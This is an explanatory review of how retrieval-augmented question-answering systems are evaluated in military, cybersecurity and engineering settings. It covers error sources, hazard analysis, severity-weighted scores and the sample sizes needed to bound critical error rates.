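# Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Safety-Critical Domains

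## How document-grounded question answering works and what can be measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A search step first fetches passages from a collection of documents, and the model then writes an answer based on them. Meta AI introduced the method in 2020. Without RAG, a language model relies only on what it learned in training. It has no access to an organisation's internal files or to information after a certain date, and it sometimes produces fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. With RAG, an organisation can add a new manual to the collection and get answers from it without retraining the model.

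Military staffs, security teams and engineers have large collections of documents and little time to search them, so retrieval-augmented generation appeals to them. But where a wrong answer can send a patrol to the wrong place or a lorry onto a weak bridge, somebody has to establish how often the system errs, and how, before people act on its answers. Most research has been on other fields. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 128 highly cited studies by field. Sixteen were on medical or biomedical uses and five on security, while neither military use nor civil engineering had its own category.

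### One question, from document to answer

*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes MATE (Mission Assistant for Training and Evaluation), a simple system that answers pilots' questions about air combat without an internet connection. To test it, Dantas loaded one chapter of Robert Shaw's manual *Fighter Combat* (1985) and asked it five questions. One was about the main weaknesses of the Fighting Wing doctrine, an early scheme for two fighters working as a pair.

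Before anyone asks a question, MATE converts the chapter to plain text and cuts it into chunks, passages of a fixed maximum length, here 1,200 characters or about 200 words. Neighbouring chunks share 250 characters, so a sentence at the border usually appears whole in one of them. The size is a compromise. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, warn that chunks that are too small leave certain questions unanswerable, while chunks that are too long add noise to the answer. A badly placed cut can also separate a passage from the words the search needs to find it. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, give the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the reason began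 "In addition, the country faces the Pacific Ocean". The country's name was in a different chunk, and the search missed the chunk with the reason.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers (384 of them in MATE) in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The question goes through the same model. For a question with the list $\mathbf{q}$ and a chunk with the list $\mathbf{c}$, the measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them,

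$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{c})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The trouble is that closeness of meaning is not the same as containing the answer. The user's words may differ from the manual's. And a passage in praise of the Fighting Wing shares most of its subject and vocabulary with a passage that criticises it.

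The search returns the k chunks with the highest cosine similarity to the question. In MATE, k is five, so the language model never receives a passage ranked sixth, even if it contains the answer. Many systems therefore fetch a longer list and add a reranker, another model that scores each chunk against the question and reorders the list. The reranker can also discard a relevant chunk that the search found. In one case that Leung and colleagues collected, the question was which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The reranker dropped the chunk with the eight-year sentence, and the system named the defendant who got four years.

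Next the system combines an instruction, the retrieved chunks and the question into the prompt, the text sent to the language model. MATE caps the chunks at 4,000 characters in total. Five chunks of 1,200 characters make 6,000, so the first three fit whole, the fourth loses about two thirds of its text and the fifth is left out. Barnett and colleagues list this failure as "not in context". An evaluator who inspects only the search results would miss it and count the question as a success.

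Finally, the model writes the answer. MATE instructs the model to keep strictly to the chapter and to state explicitly when a question falls outside it. Models do not always comply. They combine facts that do not belong together, get sums wrong, fill gaps from their training, and answer when they should abstain (decline because the documents support no answer). One question in Leung and colleagues' set was how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The documents contained nothing about this, but the system answered that the company had raised none.

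Dantas ran each question through MATE with three different language models, and three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated the answers from 1 to 5. All three pilots gave all three models a 3 on the weaknesses of the Fighting Wing formation, while the models' average ratings on its advantages ranged from 4.33 to 4.67. Because the low score was the same for every model, Dantas suspects the retrieved text and names the cap on the prompt as one possible cause. Nine ratings are weak evidence, but Leung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample. They examined by hand 377 wrong answers about financial, legal and medical documents and marked the earliest step that had gone wrong: chunking in 77 cases, retrieval in 161, reranking in 46 and generation in 93. About three quarters of the errors therefore began before the language model generated an answer. Fabrication, which gets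 most of the public attention, was the main error type in only 34 of the 832 wrong answers sorted by their automatic classifier. That figure is rough because the classifier matched the human labels for error type only 40 per cent of the time.

### What can be measured

*GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the whole process as $a = f(q, R(q))$, where $q$ is the question, $R(q)$ the set of retrieved passages, $f$ the language model and $a$ its answer. To test such a system, an evaluator also needs a reference answer, $a^*$, which the test treats as correct, and a gold passage, which is the chunk that the test question came from and that the search should return. Most measures compare two of these items, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines them as pairwise comparisons.

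Correctness compares $a$ with $a^*$. Faithfulness compares $a$ with $R(q)$ and measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer, whether or not those passages are right. Answer relevance compares $a$ with $q$, and is low when the answer does not address the question, even if it is true and well supported. Retrieval measures depend only on where the gold passage ranks among the results. Answerability is a property of the test question. A question is answerable from a given passage if that passage alone is enough to answer it.

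An expert can make these comparisons by reading. Two cheaper substitutes are word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count words or word sequences shared with the reference answer, and the LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another system's answer. An evaluator has to compare a judge's scores with scores from people to find out how far to trust the judge.

An answer can be faithful to the retrieved document and still be incorrect, and in safety-critical work that error can get someone hurt. Suppose a 2019 inspection report gives a bridge a load limit of 20 tonnes, and a 2025 report lowers the limit to 12 because of corrosion. Both reports are in the collection. A transport planner asks for the limit, the search returns the 2019 report, and the system answers "20 tonnes". This answer is faithful to the report, relevant to the question, and cites a genuine document, but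 it is 8 tonnes above the current limit.

Faithfulness and correctness compare an answer with different texts, so an answer can pass one check and fail the other. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a language model to break the answer into single statements and label each one. For faithfulness, the model checks the statements against the retrieved context, and "20 tonnes" passes. For correctness, it checks them against the reference answer. A statement that the reference doesn't directly support counts as a false positive, and a reference statement that supports nothing in the answer counts as a false negative. If the reference is "12 tonnes", the planner's answer produces one false positive, one false negative and no true positives. *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), which presents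 a method for detecting unfaithful output, acknowledges that bad sources can mislead a faithful system.

An answer can also be correct but unfaithful. A model might correctly answer "12 tonnes" from a news story in its training data when the only retrieved passage gives 20. The planner who looks up the source then finds a different number.

Old documents can also make a correctness score unreliable, because in practice the score measures agreement with the reference answer. If the test writer took the question from the 2019 report, the reference answer is 20 tonnes, and the dangerous answer gets full marks on every measure.

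### Doctrine, vulnerability records and engineering codes

Barnett and colleagues concluded in 2024 that validating a RAG system is feasible only once it is in operation. In bridge engineering or military operations, that would mean learning from accidents. The alternative is to build a test from the documents beforehand. *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, November 2025) presents a framework that does this automatically. Language models write synthetic questions and reference answers from a domain's documents, discard the poor ones, and score the RAG system's replies. The University of Houston group, sponsored by the US Army's DEVCOM Analysis Center, tested the framework on 500 questions in each of three domains: military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering.

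The documents in these domains differ in ways that change what a test must check. Military doctrine prescribes what units do and under which conditions, and it is dense with abbreviations. A typical question from the RAGalyst set is what a reconnaissance team (R&S team) must do when it makes contact with the enemy. The reference answer is that it must return to the RP. The Army training circular used for the question defines RP as "release point" and ORP as "objective rally point" in a figure legend. If the legend and the rule fall in different chunks, a model may well expand RP as "rally point" and give the wrong destination in a sentence that looks correct.

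There is plenty of public doctrine to test on. *SALUTE* (Park, In et al., 2026) gathered 8,119 open US defence publications, and one of its question types covers conditions, constraints and exceptions. But doctrine comes in series of closely related documents, which makes retrieval harder. *Didact* (Bodhankar, Joshi et al., 2026) tested a prototype for Australian defence documents on 50 questions. For 16 of them, the top citation was the wrong document, usually one on a similar theme from the same series.

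The main catalogue of cybersecurity flaws, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), gives each publicly known software flaw a number and a brief description. A typical question is which versions of a product a flaw affects and which release repairs it. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one tracker had counted 97,664 new CVE records for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025. That is about 300 a day, so a week-old index lacks about two thousand flaws. Test questions also go out of date, because a vendor may add affected versions or withdraw a faulty repair after the evaluator has set the reference answer. Some of the most natural questions have no answer in the record, and the right response to them may be to abstain. One such question is which flaw to patch first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) points out that to decide this, a security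 team needs to know whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how exposed its own machines are and what the business stands to lose.

Engineering answers are numbers with units, and the information needed to determine a number is seldom all in one place. For example, a typical design code lists how much concrete must cover the steel in a beam exposed to de-icing salt in a table organized by exposure class, but defines the classes in a different clause. A chunk containing only the table is therefore not enough to answer the question. Azad and colleagues worked with the US manual on road signs and signals, which has 678 sections, 485 figures and 68 tables, with cross-references between them. Its provisions are also ranked, in descending order, as Standard (mandatory), Guidance, Option or Support (explanatory only). An answer that presents Guidance as a Standard misstates an engineer's obligations,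 even if it changes almost none of the provision's wording.

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) splits two Chinese codes, one for concrete structures and one for steel, into chunks first by heading and then by length. Its citations include the code and clause numbers so that an engineer can look up the rule. Gao and colleagues expect bridge inspection to need longer stretches of text, because deterioration shows only across successive reports, whereas a few lines of network log may be enough for a cybersecurity question.

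### Few experts and closed networks

Only a specialist can tell that "rally point" is wrong, and specialists are expensive. Dantas had three pilots each rate 15 answers, which was too few to compare the models statistically or analyse how far the pilots agreed. Barnett and colleagues checked answers to biomedical questions themselves and found that the automatic evaluation was harsher than they were. They admitted that, since they were not biomedical experts, the model might contain more biomedical knowledge than they had.

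Secrecy makes the shortage worse. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) notes that military networks are often air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks, and so can't use language models that run on a supplier's servers. This also limits which models can be used for evaluation. RAGalyst's judge, for example, is GPT-4o-mini, which runs in OpenAI's cloud. Applying the method to classified manuals would require running a different judge on local hardware and checking its scores against experts again.

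The published evidence on closed collections comes from publicly available substitutes. Dantas used a commercially available book because he could not disclose classified documents. Bodhankar and colleagues randomly labelled some public reports "classified", which tests the access controls but does not show how well the system would answer questions about files that are actually secret.

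## Deciding which errors matter and how rare they must be

There are too few specialists to check everything, so an evaluator has to decide early which errors they should focus on. A wrong page number and a wrong load limit lower a system's accuracy by the same amount, but only the wrong load limit can cause a lorry to fall through a bridge deck. Safety-critical industries use hazard analysis to decide which errors matter. The analyst starts with a harm that must not happen, works back to the events that could cause it, and then chooses tests.

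### From losses to tests

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie, 2025) lists its four steps. The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses to prevent. The second step is to diagram the control loops, showing who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. The analyst then lists the unsafe control actions, the points at which a person or component could do something harmful, act too late or fail to act. The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action might come about and lead to a loss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposed the method to developers of the most advanced AI models, who at the time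 did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards.

In the earlier example of the bridge whose load limit fell from 20 tonnes to 12, the loss is a collapse under a lorry. The control loop runs from the planner through the system to the route order and the driver. The unsafe control action is supplying a limit from a superseded report. In the loss scenario, the chunk with the old limit carries no date, and the planner sees a citation and checks nothing else. Every component has worked as its designers intended. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, recommends STPA for this reason, since its inventors meant it for combinations of hardware, software and people in which losses occur even though every part works properly.

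Schulker, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, analyzed a question-answering system for military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages each. Schulker defined the loss as a planning decision based on faulty information and the hazard as a wrong answer from the system, then identified 17 unsafe control actions. In one, the search fails to return relevant records that exist, and in another, the language model gives a non-factual response. Four involve lateness, and one is a human failing to oversee the outputs. When Schulker compared the usual classes of metrics with this list, some had no bearing on the losses, and Schulker found no help in the research literature on language models for measuring the information-security risks. Correctness scores also miss lateness, since they give full marks to a right answer that arrives after the staff has issued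 its order.

Writing such a list from scratch is hard. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) report that even experts in AI and in the subject matter struggle to produce a sufficiently complete set of hazards, and that long lists overwhelm the managers and users who must set priorities. Their work, done at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, supports the Pentagon office responsible for developmental testing. They applied STPA to the hazards of generative AI described in earlier literature and reduced the result to six scenarios for RAG systems. In all six, a person enters a query, the system generates an output, the person acts or makes a decision, and harm may follow.

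AI specialists rate each scenario's technical risk, which is how prevalent the hazard is likely to be in this system. Users and mission specialists rate how badly the hazard would affect the mission. The team uses these ratings to decide what to test first, and can then test at up to four levels. At the model level, testers consult benchmarks and model cards (developers' summaries of a model's abilities and limits). At the component level, they measure retrieval and faithfulness. At the capability level, they score the finished answers or attack the system to see whether it resists misuse. At the system level, they test the software together with the people who use it and the safeguards around it.

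The worked case is a fictional intelligence unit, recast as business analysts who use RAG to follow competitors and answer senior leaders' questions quickly.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Levels of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | High | Moderate | Model, capability, system |
| A user engages in unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | Capability, system |
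| The system produces unacceptable content from a harmless prompt | Low | Low | Model, capability |
| Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected | High | High | Model, component, capability, system |
| The user cannot correct output of unacceptable quality | Low | High | System |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | System |

Undetected bad output is the only scenario that rates high on both counts and the only one with tests at all four levels. The questions behind its technical rating also apply well to manuals and codes: whether users will ask for complex reasoning or synthesis, whether the documents contradict one another, whether they answer the question directly or the system has to infer the answer, and how users will judge whether an answer is good enough. A collection of successive bridge inspection reports would do badly on most of these.

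The ratings do not apply to other systems because they illustrate a method on an invented case, and Charnetzki and Pomales publish no test results that would confirm them. For example, a security team that opened its vulnerability assistant to the public would have to reconsider the risk of malicious use.

### Errors that users do not catch

A bad answer goes undetected when the system produces it and the user accepts it. Scoring answers against references shows how often the system produces one. To find out how often users accept one, somebody has to watch users at work. Roughly, the share of questions that end in a harmful decision is

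$$P(\text{critical error}) \times P(\text{user accepts and acts on it} \mid \text{critical error}).$$

Suppose one system makes critical errors in 2 per cent of its answers but displays the source page beside each answer, and its users catch 90 per cent of the errors. A second system makes critical errors in only 1 per cent of its answers but writes smooth summaries, and its users catch half. Users therefore act on a critical error in 0.2 per cent of cases with the first system and 0.5 per cent with the second. An evaluator who had only the answer scores would choose the second system, even though it is more dangerous.

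Whether users catch an error also depends on their experience and working conditions. An experienced reconnaissance officer may notice that "rally point" should be "release point" when a new officer would have no reason to doubt it. A test with rested experts and no deadline will tend to overstate how well the system performs. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025), a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, warns that users may become less vigilant about checking facts over time. O'Brien suggests recording each participant's experience, expertise, mental workload and available time, along with their success rate and completion time with and without the system.

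Charnetzki and Pomales propose comparing how users handle hazards with and without the safeguards meant to reveal them, such as displayed sources and checks on the output, but they leave the detailed design open. In a practical version, staff would do ordinary tasks on their own documents, and testers would plant errors in some of the answers beforehand so that they know which ones a careful user should reject. The main result would be the share of planted errors that users accept. Testers should also count the correct answers that users reject, because a user who rejects every answer would catch all the errors but get no benefit from the system.

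The same session can cover two more of MITRE's scenarios by testing whether users who notice an error can find the right value in the time available, or override the output and fall back on another method, and whether users rely on the system more as the day goes on. A group doing the same tasks from the manuals alone provides a baseline. People misread manuals too, so an error rate that looks alarming may still be lower than the organisation's current one.

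### Grading an error by its consequences

Hazard analysis identifies the harms, but the evaluator still needs a rule for judging individual answers. The most developed example of such a rule comes from air traffic control. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 500 transcribed radio instructions. The models retrieved no documents. They had to identify what each instruction ordered and extract its critical information units, such as the aircraft's callsign, the altitude, the runway, and any condition on when to act ("after passing RIVER").

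The team asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate, from 0 to 10, how serious it would be to miss or misread each unit. Callsign, altitude and runway each averaged about 8.8, heading 7.2, conditions 5.1, radio frequency 3.9 and speed 2.6. The team used these ratings to set weights of 1.0 for callsign, altitude and runway, 0.8 for heading, 0.5 for a condition, and 0.4 for frequency or speed.

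There are two obvious ways to turn weights into a score. If $w_i$ is the weight of unit $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the model recovers it and 0 when it does not, the linear score is the weighted average

$$\text{Linear}=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and the geometric score is

$$\text{Geometric}=\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \log(\epsilon+m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, here 0.00001, that keeps the logarithm defined when a unit is missing. In the linear score, success on minor units can make up for failure on an important one. In the geometric score, it largely cannot.

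One instruction tells an Air Malta flight to turn right to heading 240 and contact the tower on a given frequency. Its units are weighted 1.0 for the callsign, 0.8 for the heading, 0.4 for the frequency and 0.2 for the name of the station to contact, for a total of 2.4. A model that misses only the heading gets a linear score of 0.67 (1.6/2.4), although the pilot no longer knows where to fly. Its geometric score is 0.02. If it misses only the frequency, its linear score is 0.83 and its geometric score is 0.15.

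GPT-5.4, tested in April 2026, did best of the eight models when given only the task definition. It scored 0.737 on F1, a standard measure that combines how many units a model finds with how many of its reported units are right, and 0.541 on the geometric score. Geometric scores were lower because of the rule that other units cannot make up for a missing one, not because of the controllers' weights. In the paper's checks, setting every weight to 1 only lowered GPT-5.4's geometric score to 0.530, while keeping the controllers' weights and using the linear formula gave 0.774, higher than its F1. Applying the weights to F1 itself raised the score of all eight models.

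The choice of compulsory units also mattered far more than their exact weights. When Chang and colleagues made conditions optional, GPT-5.4's geometric score rose from 0.541 to 0.713. Dropped conditions were involved in half of the near-zero scores across the eight models. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words but permit different things. Military doctrine and engineering codes contain many such conditions, so an evaluator in those fields should first decide whether an answer that omits one can count as correct.

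The geometric score is a poor basis for a pass mark because its absolute value depends partly on an arbitrary constant, $\epsilon$. In the Air Malta example, raising $\epsilon$ to 0.001 lifts the score for the missed frequency from 0.15 to 0.32. The paper reports that changing $\epsilon$ across four orders of magnitude leaves the scores unchanged, which seems inconsistent with the formula, though the order of the models may well be stable.

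Strict matching also produces false critical errors. GPT-5.4 kept the number in 86 of 93 instructions with a numeric heading, but often put it inside a neighbouring phrase, which the scoring counted as a miss. An expert should read the answer before anyone rejects a system for a critical error.

The best evidence for the geometric score is that it agrees with controllers more closely than F1 or the linear score does. Five controllers rated each of 200 model outputs for how well it preserved the instruction's meaning. The correlation with their ratings was 0.44 for F1, 0.59 for the linear score and 0.68 for the geometric score. Even the geometric score leaves more than half of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

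An evaluator can use the approach without the arithmetic. The reconnaissance rule has a condition (contact with the enemy), an actor (the R&S team), an action (return) and a destination (the release point). An answer with the wrong destination gets three of the four right but is useless. For a vulnerability record, the compulsory units would include the product, the affected versions and the release that fixes the vulnerability. For an engineering limit, they would include the value, its unit, whether it is a minimum or maximum, and the conditions under which it applies.

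Experts do not always agree on how serious an error is. When Chang and colleagues asked the 40 controllers to classify typical mistakes in pilots' readbacks (repetitions of an instruction back to the controller), 92.5 per cent rated a wrong or missing critical value "critical" or "extreme", but 45 per cent gave a dropped condition either rating. Separating critical errors from the rest is therefore easy in the clearest cases but contentious in the middle. The team running a test has to decide in advance how to classify the contested types, and the cautious choice is to treat them as critical. If the team waits until it has seen the results, it will be tempted to classify the errors it has found as non-critical.

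Language models can also assign the grades, but they need clear definitions. GPT-4o-mini, which RAGalyst uses as its judge, rated the risk too low in 46 per cent of 1,000 readbacks when given only a list of error types. With risk definitions, rules and examples in the prompt, it rated the risk too low in 5 per cent, but still chose the right level in only 54 per cent.

Severity is worth measuring because systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in how serious their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 language models 10,000 general-knowledge questions and graded the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered wrongly 58.6 per cent of the time. But according to curves fitted to the upper part of the scale, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer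 for Ministral.

Wang reports that 85 of 210 pairs of models have similar accuracy but clearly different curves. That count relies on human scores for only about 35 answers from each of 15 models. With automatic scores for all 21 models, the count is 31, which is the safer figure. The scale also measures how far an answer departs from the truth, not how much harm it can do, so "20 tonnes" in place of "12 tonnes" would probably be scored as a moderate factual error.

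### When weighting changes a decision

The usual next step is to fold the grades into a single weighted error rate. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested this on 150 questions about UK building regulations. Questions bearing directly on life safety, such as escape routes and structure, had a weight of 3. Those on compliance or property risk had 2, and general ones 1. With $e_i$ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the weighted error rate is

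$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights changed the error rate by only about 4 per cent of its value. The average difference over 97 runs of the system was half a percentage point. In 87 of the 95 runs with an uncertainty interval for the difference, that interval included zero.

This result was almost inevitable. The ratio of the weighted error rate to the plain error rate equals the average weight of the wrongly answered questions divided by the average weight of all questions. In He's set, 93 questions had a weight of 3, 50 had 2 and 7 had 1, which averages 2.57. Even if every error had been on a life-safety question, the ratio would have been 3 divided by 2.57, or 1.17, so the weights could have raised the error rate by at most 17 per cent. When most of a test is critical, the plain error rate already mainly measures errors on critical questions.

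If only one question in ten is critical, and critical questions have a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1, the average weight is 1.9. A system whose errors all fall on critical questions then has a weighted error rate more than five times its unweighted rate. Weighting can change a decision when critical questions are a minority, the weights are far apart, and the systems being compared fail on different kinds of questions.

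Attaching the weight to the question also means that every wrong answer to it gets the same penalty. If a regulation requires an escape stair to be at least 800 mm wide, an answer of 900 mm wastes floor space, while an answer of 700 mm slows an evacuation. Both answers lose 3 points because the question concerns life safety, and only a grade given to the answer itself can distinguish them.

The weights are also not very reliable. In He's study, a second, blind rating of the 150 questions gave the same weight for only 91. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.226.

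Suppose a buyer is comparing two systems on the same 500 questions. System A makes 10 minor errors and no critical ones, so its accuracy is 98.0 per cent. System B makes 4 critical errors and no others, so its accuracy is 99.2 per cent. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose System B.

System A made 10 minor errors and system B made 4 critical ones. If a critical error counts three times as much as a minor one, B has 12 penalty points to A's 10, so A wins. If it counts twice as much, B has only 8 and wins. The result flips at a ratio of 2.5, and nobody has measured what the ratio should be. Even at three to one, A would lose if it had made 13 minor errors, yet an engineer is unlikely to accept four unsafe load limits to avoid 13 misquoted paragraph numbers.

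Critical errors therefore need their own count and limit. The evaluator first checks whether each system keeps its critical errors below the limit, then compares minor errors only among the systems that do. Minor errors still matter because they waste time and wear down trust, but no reduction in minor errors makes up for a critical one. A weighted average that covers only minor errors does little harm.

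The figures for A and B are still weak evidence. If the two systems were equally prone to critical errors, and no question caused a critical error in both, B would make all four by chance one time in sixteen. B's advantage in accuracy is no better supported. If the systems were equally accurate, a split of 10 errors to 4 or wider in B's favour would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. With critical errors this rare, 500 questions may be too few to choose between the systems.

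### How many questions are enough

System A made no critical error in 500 answers, but its true rate need not be zero. Suppose the true rate is $p$. The chance of getting $n$ answers in a row without a critical error is $(1-p)^n$, provided that the questions are independent. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\log(1-p)=\log 0.05\approx-3$. For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

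$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statisticians' rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n independent test answers, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. For 500 answers without an error, the bound is 0.6 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

Published tests of RAG systems in these fields are small by this standard. At best, the 500 questions per domain in the RAGalyst study could have supported a limit of 0.6 per cent, and the 50 questions in the Didact test a limit of about 6 per cent. The approximation is inaccurate for the five questions that Dantas put to MATE, where the exact bound is 45 per cent. These studies were not designed to show that critical errors were rare, and readers should not take them as proof of it.

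A single critical error raises the number of questions considerably.

| Critical errors found | Questions needed to show a rate below 1 per cent | Questions needed to show a rate below 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 775 | about 7,750 |

The evaluator has to set the number of questions in advance, because someone who keeps adding questions until the result looks acceptable will eventually pass a bad system by luck. A developer also cannot repair system B's four errors, run the same 500 questions again and claim a bound of 0.6 per cent. The repaired system has been fitted to those questions, so the developer needs new ones to support the claim.

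A test this strict will also reject good systems. If the limit is 0.1 per cent and a system's true rate of critical errors is half that, it has only a 22 per cent chance of giving 3,000 answers without one. A system with a true rate of 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the limit, passes 74 per cent of the time. A plan that allows one or two critical errors in a larger set rejects fewer good systems, but experts have to read more answers. At two minutes per answer, 3,000 answers already take 100 hours. An automatic judge saves most of that time, but any critical error it misses makes the bound too optimistic.

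The limit on critical errors should start from the number of harmful decisions an organisation could tolerate over a given period. Suppose a headquarters asks 200 questions a day. At a critical error rate of 0.6 per cent, it receives more than one critical error a day. At 0.1 per cent, it receives one every five days. If user tests show that staff catch four out of five of these errors, they act on one every 25 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the loss at stake and on how often the same staff make mistakes using only the manuals. If it is not acceptable, the organisation can improve the system, help users catch more errors, or keep the most dangerous questions away from it.

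### Shared documents and unrealistic questions

The rule of three fails if its conditions are not met. O'Brien names two for any test that marks answers as pass or fail. The trials must be independent, so that earlier ones do not affect later ones, and they must be interchangeable. Otherwise, the confidence intervals are misleading. Asking all the questions in a single conversation can break independence, because earlier answers remain in the model's prompt and can influence later ones. Asking the same question three times also does not count as asking three independent questions.

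Shared documents are a less visible cause of errors that occur together. If ten test questions come from one bridge inspection report and the system handles that report badly, perhaps because the scan is poor, all ten answers may be wrong. Ten correct answers from the same report therefore provide little more assurance than one or two would.

A common approximation gives the effective number of questions. With $m$ questions per document and a correlation $\rho$ between errors on the same document,

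$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

A test set might contain 500 questions, ten from each of 50 documents. If errors are unrelated ($\rho=0$), the effective number of questions is 500 and the bound stays at 0.6 per cent. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the effective number is 179 and the bound is about 1.7 per cent. If questions on the same document always succeed or fail together ($\rho=1$), the effective number is 50 and the bound is 6 per cent. Writing one question on each of 500 documents is therefore better than writing ten on each of 50.

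*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) contains 400 questions about the records of 43 patients. If a system answered all of them without a critical error, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its critical error rate of 0.75 per cent when applied to the questions, but about 7 per cent when applied to the patients.

To estimate the uncertainty of accuracy scores, Stinard resampled whole patients instead of single questions, and cautioned that 43 patients is near the lower limit for the technique. He also grouped related questions, which turned 150 items into 125 units. This is good practice for ordinary accuracy, but when a test finds no critical errors, every resample also has none, so the computed interval runs from zero to zero. In that case, the cautious choice is to use the number of documents as $n$.

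The same goes for user tests. If users catch all of 60 planted errors, the upper bound on the share they miss is 5 per cent, but only if the trials are independent. If six people share the 60 trials, the trials are not independent, because the result depends heavily on how careful those six people are.

Even a large, independent set of test questions supports claims only about questions of the same kind, so finding no errors on well-formed questions puts no bound on the error rate for messier ones. Test writers tend to produce complete, well-spelled questions that have an answer. O'Brien expects real users to make typing errors, use local jargon, leave out context and build false assumptions into their questions. The documents also cause difficulties, including poor scans, tables that run over several pages, and obsolete versions.

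The critical error rate also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a test has 450 simple lookups and 50 questions whose answers depend on a condition, and the system makes one critical error, on a conditional question. The overall rate is 0.2 per cent, but if half of the questions in real use are conditional, the expected rate is 1 per cent. For the conditional questions alone, one error in 50 gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 9 per cent.

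Testers can include extra questions of a dangerous kind to find critical errors efficiently. The readback test by Chang and colleagues did this deliberately, with 100 examples of each of ten types, and they warn against using it to estimate how often errors occur in live traffic. To get an overall error rate from such a test, an evaluator has to calculate the rate for each type of question and weight it by that type's share of real use. Those shares are usually unknown before the system goes into service, but evaluators can measure them in a trial period in which staff ask real questions and check every answer against the manual before acting on it.

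## What public benchmarks show and what they leave untested

A team choosing a system usually sees benchmark scores before it has its own results. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so different people can run the same test on different models. A score's relevance to a document-grounded system depends on what information the model had when it answered. If it had only the question, the score measures what the model remembers from training. If the testers also supplied the right passage, the score measures whether the model can use that passage. The score covers the whole system only if a search step had to find the passage in a collection, and most organisations' own collections are private.

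### The same questions with and without the documents

DesignQA, an engineering benchmark, shows how widely these results can differ. Anna Doris and colleagues based its 1,449 questions on the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a student competition to design and build a racing car, and on real design data from the MIT team. In *MCERF* (2026), Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on the questions with no rulebook, with a simple search, and with a better search of their own. They compared the results with earlier ones for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

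| Task | GPT-4o, whole rulebook | GPT-4o, simple search | GPT-5-mini, no rulebook | GPT-5-mini, simple search | GPT-5-mini, better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a numbered rule | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| List all rules on a topic | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Name a highlighted part | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Say whether a part is visible | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
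| Check a drawing against a rule | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Check performance data against a rule | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

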